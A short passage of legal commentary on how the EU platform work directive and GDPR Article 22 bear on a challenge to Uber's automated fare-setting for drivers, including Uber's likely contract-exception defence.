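The rules on disclosure, explanation and regular evaluation could still help drivers in the EU. If an evaluation finds that automated decisions have infringed drivers' rights, the platform must prevent further infringements, if necessary by changing the software. A union could also use the disclosed information to negotiate or sue. However, the directive does not prohibit software from setting fares.

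The action therefore depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which can cover pay as well as account closures. Uber might argue that the directive allows automated pay and that courts should interpret the GDPR the same way, but this argument is weak because the directive protects other EU rights. Uber has a stronger argument under the contract exception, because passengers expect a price within seconds and no employee could calculate one that fast. The foundation maintains that no exception applies. If the judges accept Uber's argument, the human-decision rule is unlikely to give the drivers another way to challenge automated fares, even in countries that have implemented it.
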